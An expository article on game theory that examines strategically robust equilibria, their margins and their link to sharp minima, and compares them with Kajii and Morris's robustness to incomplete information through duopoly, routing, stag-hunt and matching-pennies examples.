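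A polar cone has an interior only if the tangent cone is "pointed", meaning that it contains no complete line. If players can move both forward and backward along some line, any gradient in the polar cone must have zero component along it. This rules out smooth curved boundaries as well as flat edges. Suppose a single player chooses a point (x, y) in the unit disc centred at the origin and receives x. The best choice is (1, 0), which is on the boundary and has a nonzero gradient. But the boundary is smooth there, so the tangent cone is a half-plane, and if the payoff becomes x + δy the best choice moves along the circle.

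### The equivalence theorem

Lotidis and colleagues prove that the following three statements about a profile x* are equivalent.

1. x* is a strategically robust equilibrium.
2. For some m > 0, ⟨v(x*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖ for every z in TC(x*).
3. v(x*) lies in the interior of PC(x*).

Statement 2 strengthens the first-order condition by requiring the players' combined loss from any feasible move to be at least m > 0 per unit of distance. The proof establishes the equivalence through a cycle of implications.

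**From 1 to 2.** Suppose x* is strategically robust. It is an equilibrium, so ⟨v(x*), z⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible direction z. Suppose that for some nonzero z the product were exactly zero. It is the sum of one term for each player, and none of the terms is positive, so all of them must be zero. Pick a player i who moves in this direction, so that z_i is not zero, and add

ε⟨z_i, x_i − x*_i⟩/‖z_i‖

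to that player's payoff. This changes the payoff gradient by a vector of length ε at every profile, so the gradient distance is ε. At x*, however, player i now gains to first order by moving in the direction z_i, or in a feasible direction very close to it if z_i is only a limit of feasible ones. So x* is not an equilibrium of the new game. Since ε can be as small as we like, this contradicts robustness.

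It follows that ⟨v(x*), z⟩ < 0 for every nonzero z in the tangent cone. The unit vectors in the cone form a closed and bounded set, so the continuous function ⟨v(x*), z⟩ attains a maximum −m < 0 on it. Scaling z then gives statement 2.

**From 2 to 3.** Let y be any gradient within distance m of v(x*). For any z in the tangent cone,

⟨y, z⟩ = ⟨v(x*), z⟩ + ⟨y − v(x*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖ + m‖z‖ = 0,

so y is in the polar cone. A whole ball of radius m around v(x*) therefore lies in the polar cone, which puts v(x*) in its interior.

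**From 3 to 1.** Suppose a ball of radius r around v(x*) lies in the polar cone, and take any game G̃ at a gradient distance d < r. Its gradient at x*, ṽ(x*), is in the ball, so x* satisfies the first-order condition in G̃. Lotidis and colleagues end the proof here, but this condition guarantees that x* is a Nash equilibrium if G̃ is concave, not in general.

A ball of radius r − d around ṽ(x*) still lies in the polar cone, so ⟨ṽ(x*), z⟩ ≤ −(r − d)‖z‖ for every feasible z. Because ṽ is continuous, the same inequality holds at all profiles near x*, with (r − d)/2 in place of r − d. Therefore, if any player i moves a short distance from x*_i, their payoff falls all the way along the path, and x* is an equilibrium of G̃.

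### The margin

The equilibrium's margin is the largest m for which statement 2 holds. Geometrically, it is the distance from v(x*) to the boundary of the polar cone. The proof shows that x* remains an equilibrium of every game whose gradient distance from the original game is less than m.

The bound m cannot be made larger. Let z be a feasible direction of length 1 with ⟨v(x*), z⟩ = −m, and give each player i an extra payoff of (m + δ)⟨z_i, x_i − x*_i⟩, with δ small and positive. The new gradient is at distance m + δ from the old one, and its inner product with z at x* is −m + m + δ = δ > 0, so some player now gains by moving away from x*.

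In the duopoly with K = 3, the gradient at the corner is (3, 3), and both entries of a feasible direction are zero or negative. Therefore

⟨v(x*), z⟩ = 3z_1 + 3z_2 = −3(|z_1| + |z_2|) ≤ −3‖z‖,

with equality when only one firm moves. The margin is 3. If firm 1's unit cost rises from 1 to anything below 4, the equilibrium stays at (3, 3), and if it rises further, firm 1 cuts output. The margin also explains the threshold in the exponential example. If we replace the 6 in that cost function by any number above 3, the equilibrium still disappears, and with a number below 3 it survives.

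The margin is set by the worst direction of payoff change, so the equilibrium can persist under larger changes in other directions. For example, if both firms' costs rise by c, the firms stay at capacity until c = 3, when the gradient distance, √2·c, is about 4.24.

For any capacity K below 4, both marginal profits at (K, K) equal 12 − 3K, which is the margin. It falls from 9 at K = 1 to 3 at K = 3 and 0.3 at K = 3.9, and reaches zero at K = 4. With K = 4, statement 2 fails because the left side is zero in every direction. With K = 6, it fails for the same reason, and no change in payoffs could make it hold at (4, 4), because that point is then interior and the opposite of every feasible direction is also feasible.

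Concavity gives a stronger result than the theorem. Suppose the original game is concave and x* has margin m. Let G̃ be a game at a gradient distance d < m, not necessarily concave. If player i moves from x*_i to any other action x_i, however far away, then at each point on the way the rate of change of their new payoff is at most

⟨v_i(x*), x_i − x*_i⟩ + d‖x_i − x*_i‖ ≤ −(m − d)‖x_i − x*_i‖ < 0.

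Concavity bounds the first term, because the slope of a concave payoff in a fixed direction never increases as the player moves in that direction. So x* is a global equilibrium of the original game and of every game within the margin. In the duopoly with K = 3, each firm's marginal profit is at least 3 at every feasible profile. Marginal profits therefore stay positive everywhere in any game within gradient distance 3, and (3, 3) is the only equilibrium of that game.

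The margin also limits how far equilibria can move when only payoffs are close, as in the exponential example. Suppose K = 3 and the payoffs are wrong by at most δ. A firm that produces 3 − s instead of 3 loses at least 3s of its original profit, and payoff errors can offset at most 2δ of this loss, so s is at most 2δ/3 in any equilibrium of the new game. The extra cost of ε·exp(6(x_1 − 3)/ε) lowers firm 1's output by only about 0.12ε.

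Payoff errors of this kind can move an interior equilibrium much further. With K = 6, errors of 0.01 can shift a firm's best reply by up to 0.14, compared with at most 0.007 when K = 3. So the K = 3 equilibrium is not exactly invariant under payoff distance, but it is much closer to invariant than the K = 6 equilibrium.

### Strict equilibria of finite games

An equilibrium of a finite game is strict if every player would lose by switching to any other action. If players can randomize, a finite game becomes a continuous game in which each player chooses a probability for each action. A player's payoff gradient is then the list of expected payoffs from each of their actions. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that an equilibrium x* is strict exactly when ⟨v(x*), z⟩ is negative for every nonzero feasible direction z. By the equivalence theorem, the strategically robust equilibria of a finite game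 are therefore its strict equilibria.

Suppose Δ is the smallest loss any player can incur by switching actions. A player at a pure strategy can only shift probability toward other actions, and loses at least Δ per unit of probability shifted. If we measure errors by the largest mistake in any single expected payoff, the margin is Δ/2, because an error can lower the payoff of the equilibrium action and raise that of the next-best action at the same time.

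In the three-by-three example from Dán's slides, the equilibrium (M, C) is strict. Either player loses 1 by switching, so the equilibrium's margin is 1/2. The other two equilibria, (T, L) and (B, R), involve ties and are not strategically robust. Strategic robustness therefore selects the same equilibrium here as perfection and essentiality.

A strict equilibrium also survives when a player's payoff becomes slightly curved in that player's own probabilities, the change that destroyed the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. This curvature changes the gradient only slightly, so the new game counts as nearby in gradient distance even if it isn't the randomized version of any finite game.

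The margin can be tiny, however. Candogan and colleagues give this example, in which θ is a small positive number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

The only equilibrium is (B, B). It is strict, but the row player would lose only θ by switching to A, so the margin is θ/2. If we change θ to −θ, the row player chooses A with probability 2/3 in the only equilibrium. With θ = 0.001, an error of 0.002 in one payoff changes this probability from 0 to 2/3.

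### Sharp minima

Optimization theory has a one-player version of this result. A point x̄ is a sharp minimizer of a function f, with modulus γ, if f rises by at least γ per unit of distance from it:

f(x) ≥ f(x̄) + γ‖x − x̄‖ for all x.

The graph of f then lies above a cone with its tip at x̄, as the graph of |x| does. The idea goes back to Boris Polyak. *On the Geometry of Sharp Minima* (Domínguez Corella, 2026) proves that x̄ is a sharp minimizer with modulus γ exactly when it remains the only minimizer after we tilt f by subtracting any linear function with a slope of less than γ. This is equivalent to x̄ remaining a minimizer after we add any function that never changes faster than γ per unit of distance. The paper contrasts sharpness with the better-known property of tilt-stability, which lets the minimizer shift a little when f is tilted. Sharpness differs from tilt-stability in the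 same way that strategic robustness differs from the structural stability of the previous section.

The local version appears in Uderzo (2014), *On the variational behaviour of functions with positive steepest descent rate*. A local minimizer is "superstable" if it remains a local minimizer under every perturbation that is flat enough near it, and Uderzo shows that these are exactly the local sharp minimizers. One direction of the proof uses only the perturbation −ε‖x − x̄‖. If x̄ is still a local minimizer after this term is added to f, then f rises away from x̄ at a rate of at least ε.

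Linear changes are also enough to test for robustness in games. The step from statement 1 to statement 2 adds only a linear term to one player's payoff, which is the same as a constant error in that player's marginal payoff. So to test whether a duopoly equilibrium is strategically robust, we need to consider only errors in the firms' unit costs. If it remains an equilibrium under all small errors of that kind, it remains one under every small error in marginal profit, however irregular.

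The comparison also explains why strategically robust equilibria occur only at corners. A smooth function is flat at an interior minimum, so that minimum can't be sharp. Since continuous games have smooth payoffs, sharp minima can occur only on the boundary of the action space.

Before this theorem, Mertikopoulos and Zhou had used statement 3 to define what they called a sharp equilibrium, and they observed that such equilibria can only be corners. *Finite Convergence Analysis and Weak Sharp Solutions for Variational Inequalities* (2017) credits Marcotte and Zhu with a version for variational inequalities, the class of problems to which the first-order condition belongs. Their version applies to whole sets of solutions and reduces to statement 3 when there is only one solution. The new result from Lotidis and colleagues is that statement 3 is equivalent to exact survival in all nearby games,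 including games that aren't concave.

### What the definition costs

Requiring exact invariance excludes equilibria that most people would regard as reliable. The K = 6 equilibrium is essential, and a cost error moves it by no more than the size of that error, but it is not strategically robust. The definition also separates nearly identical cases. The equilibrium is strategically robust with K = 3.999, with a margin of 0.003, but not with K = 4.001. Yet if firm 1's unit cost rises by 0.1, its output is almost the same in both cases, 3.9505 in the first and 3.9495 in the second. The margin is therefore more informative than the yes-or-no answer, but it means little until we compare it with the size of the errors we expect.

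Gradient distance can also treat trivial changes as large. The extra cost with K = 3 is at a gradient distance of 6, twice the margin, yet if ε = 0.01 firm 1 gains only about 0.0015 by responding to it, on a profit of 18. Gradient distance is natural for an analyst who estimates marginal costs directly. But for someone who observes total profits to within 1%, the data barely constrain how far the true game is from the model in gradient distance.

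The choice of norm matters less. On a finite-dimensional action space, it never affects whether an equilibrium is strategically robust, though it can affect the size of the margin and which payoff errors the margin allows. If we measure the gradient distance in the duopoly by the larger of the two firms' errors, the margin at K = 3 is still 3, but it now allows both marginal profits to be wrong by almost 3 at once.

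A more serious limitation is that the definition compares only games with the same action sets, so it does not cover errors in the constraints. If the firms' capacity K is modelled as 3 but is really 3.1, both firms produce 3.1 in equilibrium instead of 3. With K = 6, an error of the same size has no effect. Corner equilibria are insensitive to payoffs because the constraints determine them, so a modeller who relies on one should be more confident about the constraints than about the payoffs.

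Finally, the theorem ensures only that a point remains a local equilibrium, which can be a weak guarantee without concavity. Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives x² − 1.01x. The payoff is 0 at x = 0, −0.01 at x = 1 and negative in between, so x = 0 is the best choice. The marginal payoff there is −1.01, so the margin is 1.01. But adding 0.02x to the payoff, a change of only 0.02 in gradient distance, raises the payoff at x = 1 to 0.01 and makes it the best choice. Since x = 0 is still a local equilibrium, a player who considers only small changes would stay there, but one who compares all the available actions would switch to x = 1.

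## Which games have an equilibrium that does not move

Debreu's and Rosen's theorems guarantee an equilibrium in every concave game with compact convex action sets, but these conditions do not guarantee a strategically robust equilibrium. The duopoly with K = 6 meets all the conditions of both theorems and is strongly monotone. Its only equilibrium is the interior point (4, 4), so it has no strategically robust one. Every game at a gradient distance of less than 2 from this duopoly also lacks a strategically robust equilibrium, because by the ε/α bound all its equilibria lie less than 2 units from (4, 4) and are therefore interior.

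### The shape of the action sets

A strategically robust equilibrium needs a pointed tangent cone, which requires each player's own feasible directions to form a pointed cone. No point of a disc meets this condition, so a game in which at least one player chooses from a disc has no strategically robust equilibrium, whatever the payoffs.

The corners of a square or a triangle meet the condition. Conversely, if every player's set has such a corner, some game on those sets has a strategically robust equilibrium. For example, each player can have a linear payoff that is highest at that corner.

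Suppose a single player chooses a point (x, y) and receives ax + by, where a and b are not both zero. On the unit disc, the best choice moves along the circle whenever the direction of (a, b) changes. On the square [−1, 1]², the best choice is a corner unless a or b is zero, and its margin is the smaller of |a| and |b|. So almost every linear payoff has a strategically robust optimum on the square, but none has one on the disc. On a regular polygon with n sides, a gradient of length 1 gives a margin of at most sin(π/n). This bound shrinks as the polygon gains sides and approaches the disc, from 0.71 for a square to 0.03 for a polygon with 100 sides.

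When the action sets are intervals, there are finitely many corners to check. At a strategically robust equilibrium, each firm's marginal profit must be positive if it produces K and negative if it produces 0. The marginal profits in the duopoly are as follows.

| Outputs | Marginal profits, K = 6 | Marginal profits, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| (K, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 9) |
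| (0, K) | (6, 0) | (9, 6) |
| (K, K) | (−6, −6) | (3, 3) |

Only (3, 3) passes.

### Matching pennies

If players randomize over finitely many actions, the corners of their strategy sets are the pure strategies, so a finite game without a pure equilibrium has no strategically robust equilibrium. The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

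That equilibrium shifts easily. If player 1 gets an extra 0.4 when both coins show heads, player 2 must play heads with probability 2/4.4, or about 0.45, to keep player 1 indifferent. Player 1's probability stays at one half because player 2's payoffs haven't changed. As with the K = 6 duopoly, the game still has no strategically robust equilibrium after small changes. At each of the four pure profiles, one player gains 2 by switching, and errors of less than 1 in each payoff can't eliminate that gain.

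### Routing games

Lotidis and colleagues remark, without proof, that several classes of games have strategically robust equilibria in all but a measure-zero set of instances. They name routing games with unsplittable traffic, Markov potential games, and Cournot markets whose firms have little or no power over the price. The remark holds for routing and Markov potential games, but the Cournot case needs a qualification.

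In a routing game, each driver picks one path through a network, and the time a road takes depends on how many drivers use it. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) credits Rosenthal (1973) with finding pure equilibria by means of a potential function, a single function that changes whenever one player switches, by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For routing, the function (here a cost, so drivers want it low) is

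Φ = Σ over roads e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)],

where n_e is the number of drivers on road e and c_e(k) is the time the road takes with k drivers on it. A driver who leaves a road removes the last term of its sum, which is exactly the time they were spending there. A driver who joins a road adds a term equal to the time they will now spend. So any choice of paths that minimizes Φ is a pure equilibrium, since a profitable switch would reduce Φ further.

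The equilibrium is strategically robust if it is also strict. It fails to be strict only if some driver is indifferent between two paths, which requires the travel times c_e(k) to satisfy one of finitely many linear equations. Each equation holds only on a measure-zero set of travel times, so for almost all travel times, every pure equilibrium is strict.

Suppose two drivers each choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes with one driver on it and 20 with two, and road B, which takes 15 and 25. Then Φ is 30 if both take A, 40 if both take B, and 25 if they take different roads. In an equilibrium where they take different roads, the driver on B would lose 5 minutes by switching and the driver on A would lose 15. The smaller loss is 5, so the equilibrium survives errors of up to 2.5 minutes in any travel time. In another equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability 3/4, and small changes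 in the times can shift that probability.

Potential games are a measure-zero part of all finite games, so Harsanyi's theorem on generic finite games doesn't cover them. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) proved in *Regular Potential Games* that almost all of them are regular, so their equilibria are isolated, essential and odd in number. A footnote in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) adds that every pure equilibrium of a regular potential game is strict. Almost every finite potential game therefore has a strategically robust equilibrium. Routing games on a fixed network are in turn a measure-zero part of potential games, so they still need the argument from linear equations. In the example with two drivers, Φ must stay the same when the drivers swap roads, which isn't true of most potential functions.

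Lotidis and colleagues call these games "nonatomic", which usually refers to a continuum of drivers who are each too small to affect traffic, but the result they cite is for finitely many drivers. With a continuum, traffic typically spreads over several roads until they take equally long, which leaves the drivers indifferent between them. A company that can split its own traffic also usually divides it until the marginal costs of the routes are equal, and that division is not at a corner.

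### Markov potential games

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, the players' actions determine their current rewards and the probability of each next state. A policy gives a player's probability of taking each action in each state, so the corners of the policy space are the deterministic policies. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov potential game as one with a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's total expected reward when that player alone changes policy.

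They prove that every such game has a deterministic equilibrium. The proof starts from a set of policies that maximizes the potential, which must be an equilibrium. If all players but one keep their policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Switching to it doesn't change the player's reward, which was already the best available, so the potential stays at its maximum and the new policies are still an equilibrium. Repeating this for each player makes all the policies deterministic.

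We still need to rule out ties. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) note in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* that deterministic equilibrium policies are generically strict among all stochastic games. Potential games are a small subset of these, so the result may not hold for generic potential games.

If the transition probabilities are fixed, then for almost all rewards in the class of Markov potential games, every deterministic equilibrium is strict. We can prove this directly. Giving every player the same extra reward for any combination of actions in any state leaves the game in the class, because the potential rises along with each player's total reward. Suppose that in some state a player is indifferent between the action their deterministic policy prescribes and another action b. If we add an extra reward for everyone when this player chooses b in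 that state and the others do as prescribed, the value of the original policies doesn't change, because they never produce this combination, but the value of switching to b does. The tie therefore holds for only one size of the extra reward. Since there are finitely many possible ties, almost all rewards in the class produce none.

Strictness also requires that play can reach every state, as Giannou and colleagues assume. Otherwise a player could change their action in an unreached state without lowering their payoff. Under this assumption, they show that any policies satisfying the first-order condition are a global equilibrium, even though the payoffs are not concave. So a strategically robust equilibrium remains a global equilibrium if the true game is a slightly different stochastic game.

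The potential has to cover the whole game, not just each state. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. Agent A receives 2 in one state and agent B receives 2 in the other, whatever they do, so each state on its own is a potential game. But the state changes exactly when the agents choose different actions. In the state that rewards A, A therefore wants to match B's action and B wants to differ, as in matching pennies. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, and so no strategically robust one.

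### Cournot markets

Suppose the price is 13 minus b times total output, where b measures how much the firms influence the price. If b = 0, a firm with unit cost c has marginal profit 13 − c at every output. It produces at capacity if c is below 13 and nothing if c is above 13, so the equilibrium is strategically robust unless some firm's cost is exactly 13. This result depends on constant unit costs, because a price-taking firm whose marginal cost rises with output will usually produce an amount strictly between zero and capacity.

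The duopoly's equilibrium is still strategically robust when b is small and positive. If K = 6 and both firms have unit cost 1, each firm's marginal profit at (6, 6) is 12 − 18b, so the corner is strategically robust if b is less than 2/3, compared with b = 1 in the original duopoly.

But once b is positive, the exceptions no longer have measure zero. Let b = 0.1 and K = 6, and let firm 1's unit cost stay at 1 while firm 2's is c. Firm 1 produces 6 units, and firm 2's marginal profit is 12.4 − c − 0.2x_2. If c is between 11.2 and 12.4, firm 2 produces an amount strictly between 0 and 6, and the equilibrium is not strategically robust. With b = 0.01, the range shrinks to between 12.82 and 12.94. Its width is proportional to b, so the exceptions are rare when the firms have little influence on the price.

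Lotidis and colleagues cite Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper on potential games for this class. Having a potential does not guarantee an equilibrium that does not move. The Cournot duopoly has the potential 12(x_1 + x_2) − x_1² − x_2² − x_1x_2, which curves downward and can peak in the interior, as it does at (4, 4) when K = 6. In routing and Markov potential games, a player who is willing to randomize among actions does just as well by choosing one of them, so the potential always has a maximum at a corner.

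### Random finite games

To see how common strategically robust equilibria are in finite games with no special structure, suppose two players have n actions each and we draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution. A cell of the payoff table is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's is the highest in its row. These two events are independent and each has probability 1/n, so each of the n² cells is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n². The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore exactly 1 for every n, and this also holds for any number of players.

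*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites Rinott and Scarsini (2000) for the result that the number of pure equilibria in a random game tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or actions grows. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) traces the case of many actions to Powers (1990). The probability of no pure equilibrium therefore tends to 1/e, or about 37%, so about 63% of large random games have at least one. A random two-by-two game is more likely to have one, since it lacks a pure equilibrium only when the best replies form a cycle, which happens with probability 1/8.

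When payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so every pure equilibrium is strict and therefore strategically robust. But the margins are small in large games. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n actions beats the next best by 1/(n + 1) on average. With two players and 100 actions each, the smaller of the two leads averages about 0.005, so the margin, which is half of that, averages about 0.0025.

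*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) shows that the Poisson law fails in games with two actions per player if payoffs can tie. Suppose two independently drawn payoffs are equal with probability α. For N players, the expected number of pure equilibria is (1 + α)^N, but the expected number of strict ones is (1 − α)^N. With 50 players and α = 0.1, these are about 117 and 0.005, so such games have many pure equilibria but almost never a strict one, which strategic robustness requires.

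### A theorem for all games

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, July 2026) proves a much more general existence theorem. Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, with any set of players, any sets of actions, and no continuity assumption. The theorem allows a wider class of mixed strategies than usual. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The theorem requires this only for finite lists.

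Allowing finitely additive strategies matters when there is no best action. Suppose a single player chooses a number x greater than 0 and at most 1, and receives 1 − x. For any x, a smaller one gives a higher payoff. A finitely additive strategy can put probability 1 on the numbers between 0 and ε for every ε > 0, while giving each individual number probability 0. Its expected payoff is 1, which is more than any single number gives.

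In compact games with continuous payoffs, the theorem agrees with an older one by Glicksberg (1952), which guarantees an ordinary mixed equilibrium. It applies, for example, to the game of pursuit on [−1, 1], which has no pure equilibrium. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 chooses 0. If δx_1 is added to player 1's payoff, an equilibrium still exists, but it shifts, with player 2 choosing δ/2 and player 1 choosing 1 with probability 1/2 + δ/4.

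Khan and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of games has payoffs that converge uniformly to those of a given game, every limit of the sequence's equilibria is an equilibrium of the given game. The gradients need not converge, so the result covers cases like the exponential cost that upset the K = 3 corner. The theorem ensures that every equilibrium of a slightly changed game is close to some equilibrium of the original, but not that every equilibrium of the original is essential, as the indifferent player on [−1, 1] shows.

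Khan and colleagues also use an unusual definition of a limit, in which strategies converge only if the expected value of every bounded function converges, including functions that jump. If demand in the K = 6 duopoly is too low by δ, each firm's equilibrium output is 4 + δ/3. As δ shrinks to zero, these outputs do not converge in this sense to the strategy of producing exactly 4, because the function that equals 1 at 4 and 0 elsewhere has expected value 0 for every positive δ but 1 when output is exactly 4. Their limits are finitely additive strategies that put all their probability arbitrarily close to 4 and none on 4 itself. These also count as equilibria of the original duopoly, with the same profits as (4, 4).

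## Equilibria when players are unsure of the payoffs

A strategically robust equilibrium survives every small change in payoffs, as long as all the players know the new payoffs. If they don't, each player has to consider what the others believe about the payoffs, what they believe about those beliefs, and so on. Through these layers of beliefs, even a small doubt about the payoffs can eliminate an equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating alone.

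### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

(Stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are both strict equilibria. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the first and 3 by leaving the second, so both are strategically robust, with margins of 1/2 and 3/2.

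Now suppose that hunter 2 has a bad leg with small probability ε, in which case hunting hare is better for hunter 2 whatever hunter 1 does. Only hunter 2 knows whether the leg is bad. If it is fine, hunter 2's phone sends a message to say so, hunter 1's phone automatically confirms receipt, hunter 2's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability ε, and the exchange ends when one is lost. This is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's "electronic mail game" of 1989.

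If ε = 0.001, the leg is fine 99.9% of the time and the phones send 999 messages on average, but in the only equilibrium neither hunter ever hunts stag.

1. With a bad leg, hunter 2 hunts hare.
2. If hunter 1 receives nothing, either the leg is bad (probability ε) or the first message failed (probability (1 − ε)ε). The chance that the leg is bad is therefore 1/(2 − ε), just over a half. Hunting stag pays less than 2 on average, so hunter 1 hunts hare.
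3. If hunter 2 sends the first message and gets no confirmation, either that message failed or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case hunter 1 hunts hare. So hunter 2 does too.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

After a hundred confirmations, both hunters know that the leg is fine, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. But the number of levels is finite, and at the last one, one hunter thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to hunt hare.

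### Robustness to incomplete information

*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) builds a definition around such examples. An ε-elaboration of a finite game G has the same players and actions as G, and with probability 1 − ε every player knows that their own payoffs are those of G. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything. Players may have private information about which case they are in, but they are assumed to start from the same probabilities, known as a common prior.

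An equilibrium of G is robust to incomplete information if, for every η > 0, every ε-elaboration with small enough ε has an equilibrium in which each action profile occurs with a probability within η of its probability in the original equilibrium. The hunters with phones are playing an ε-elaboration of the stag hunt, and in its only equilibrium they both hunt hare. Since ε can be as small as we like, (stag, stag) is not robust.

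Kajii and Morris's results depend on allowing any payoffs in the unlikely cases. They note that the results would be quite different if the payoffs always had to be within ε of the original ones. Their definition therefore concerns large payoff changes that are unlikely to occur, whereas strategic robustness concerns small changes that have certainly occurred.

### p-dominance

We can judge whether an equilibrium is robust by how confident each player must be that the others will play it. An action profile is p-dominant, for a list of probabilities p = (p_1, …, p_N), if each player i's action is a best reply whenever i thinks the probability that the others will play their actions in the profile is at least p_i. A dominant action is a best reply whatever the others do, so its p_i can be 0. At a strict equilibrium, every p_i can be less than 1.

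A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability q gets 4q from stag and 3 from hare. Stag is therefore a best reply if q is at least 3/4, and hare if the probability of the other hunting hare is at least 1/4. Kajii and Morris prove that a p-dominant equilibrium is robust if

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N < 1.

(Hare, hare) meets this condition, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. (Stag, stag) does not, since 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2.

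The proof limits how far doubt can spread. Suppose both hunters plan to hunt hare, but something is wrong with the payoffs with probability ε. A hunter whose payoffs are normal abandons hare only if they think it more than 3/4 likely that the other has done so. Among the cases that this hunter can't tell apart, the ones where the other has already abandoned hare must then have over three times the probability of the rest. So even if we arrange the information to do as much damage as possible, each round of doubt takes in at most a third as much new probability as the round before, and the total is at most

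ε(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.5ε.

If payoffs are normal 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both hunt hare at least 98.5% of the time. For stag, doubt spreads whenever a hunter thinks it more than 1/4 likely that the other has given up. Each round of doubt can therefore be up to three times as large as the one before, and the total has no such limit. In general, Kajii and Morris prove that the total probability of doubt for a p-dominant equilibrium is at most ε(1 − min p_i)/(1 − Σp_i) by solving a linear program over all possible information structures.

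They show that a game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium for almost all payoffs. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the "risk-dominant" one, for which the product of the players' losses from deviating from it alone is larger. In the stag hunt, this product is 9 for hare and 1 for stag, so hare is robust.

The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of players grows. Suppose N players each receive 3 if they all choose A, 1 if they all choose B, and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing A is p-dominant with p_i = 1/4, so the theorem covers three players but not four. A potential function can establish robustness in larger games. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) reviews results showing that an equilibrium is robust if it is the only one that maximizes the potential. Here the common payoff is itself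 a potential, so everyone choosing A is robust for any N. The stag hunt has a potential equal to 3 at (hare, hare), 1 at (stag, stag) and 0 elsewhere, which also selects hare.

### A strict equilibrium that fails although it is the only one

A game may have no robust equilibrium. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players sit in a circle, and each plays heads, tails or safe. Playing safe gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the player they are matched against chooses the other side of the coin, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player chooses safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and it is not robust even though it is strict, with a margin of 1/8.

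Now suppose that with a small probability player 3 has a reason to play heads regardless. If player 1 thinks this is at least 2/3 likely, then tails has an expected payoff of at least 1/3, which is more than player 1 gets by playing safe. Player 2, suspecting that player 1 plays tails, plays heads; player 3 then plays tails, and so on around the circle. For every ε, Kajii and Morris construct an ε-elaboration in which this chain reaches every case, so that nobody ever plays safe. The argument also works for all games with nearly the same payoffs, because it has some slack.

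This equilibrium is essential and strategically robust, but not robust to incomplete information. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, by contrast, is robust to incomplete information but not strategically robust.

### How much to worry about the chain

The chain of beliefs has to be long, because each link can't be much less likely than the one before and together they have to cover almost all the probability. Kajii and Morris show that if the number of possible states is capped while ε shrinks, every strict equilibrium is robust. The same is true if the players' private information is independent, because then players learn nothing from their own information about what the others have seen. They add that a fair test with M states would compare ε with 1/M, which makes the chain possible again.

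A common prior limits which equilibria a chain of beliefs can undo. If the hunters may start from different probabilities, each can be almost certain, at every link, that the other is one link closer to the start of the chain. A chain that starts with a hunter who is sure to hunt stag then undoes (hare, hare) too.

Strict equilibria also survive if nearby games are close in a stronger sense. An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. In the story of the phones, the normal payoffs are almost certain but never common 1/2-belief. If the normal payoffs are common p-belief with high probability, for p close to 1, every strict equilibrium of the original game survives. Kambhampati (2025) proves in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* that two standard measures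 of this stronger closeness agree.

People may not reason through a hundred levels of belief, but Kajii and Morris argue that this is no reason to expect them to act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. If the payoffs are not public and one action is an equilibrium action regardless of who knows what, choosing that action is a sensible rule of thumb. In the stag hunt, that action is hunting hare.

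### Continuous actions and correlated equilibria

A second theorem covers matching pennies, using correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws an action profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but there are often others. In the stag hunt, a coin toss that sends both hunters after stag or both after hare is a correlated equilibrium.

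Kajii and Morris prove that if a finite game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. In an ε-elaboration, the players' private information plays the same role as the mediator's messages in a correlated equilibrium. Players who know that their payoffs are the original ones already choose optimally, and each player lacks this knowledge with probability at most ε. If M is the largest difference between two payoffs of the same player, no player could gain more than εM on average in the original payoffs by changing how they respond to their information. As ε shrinks, the outcomes therefore approach the game's only correlated equilibrium.

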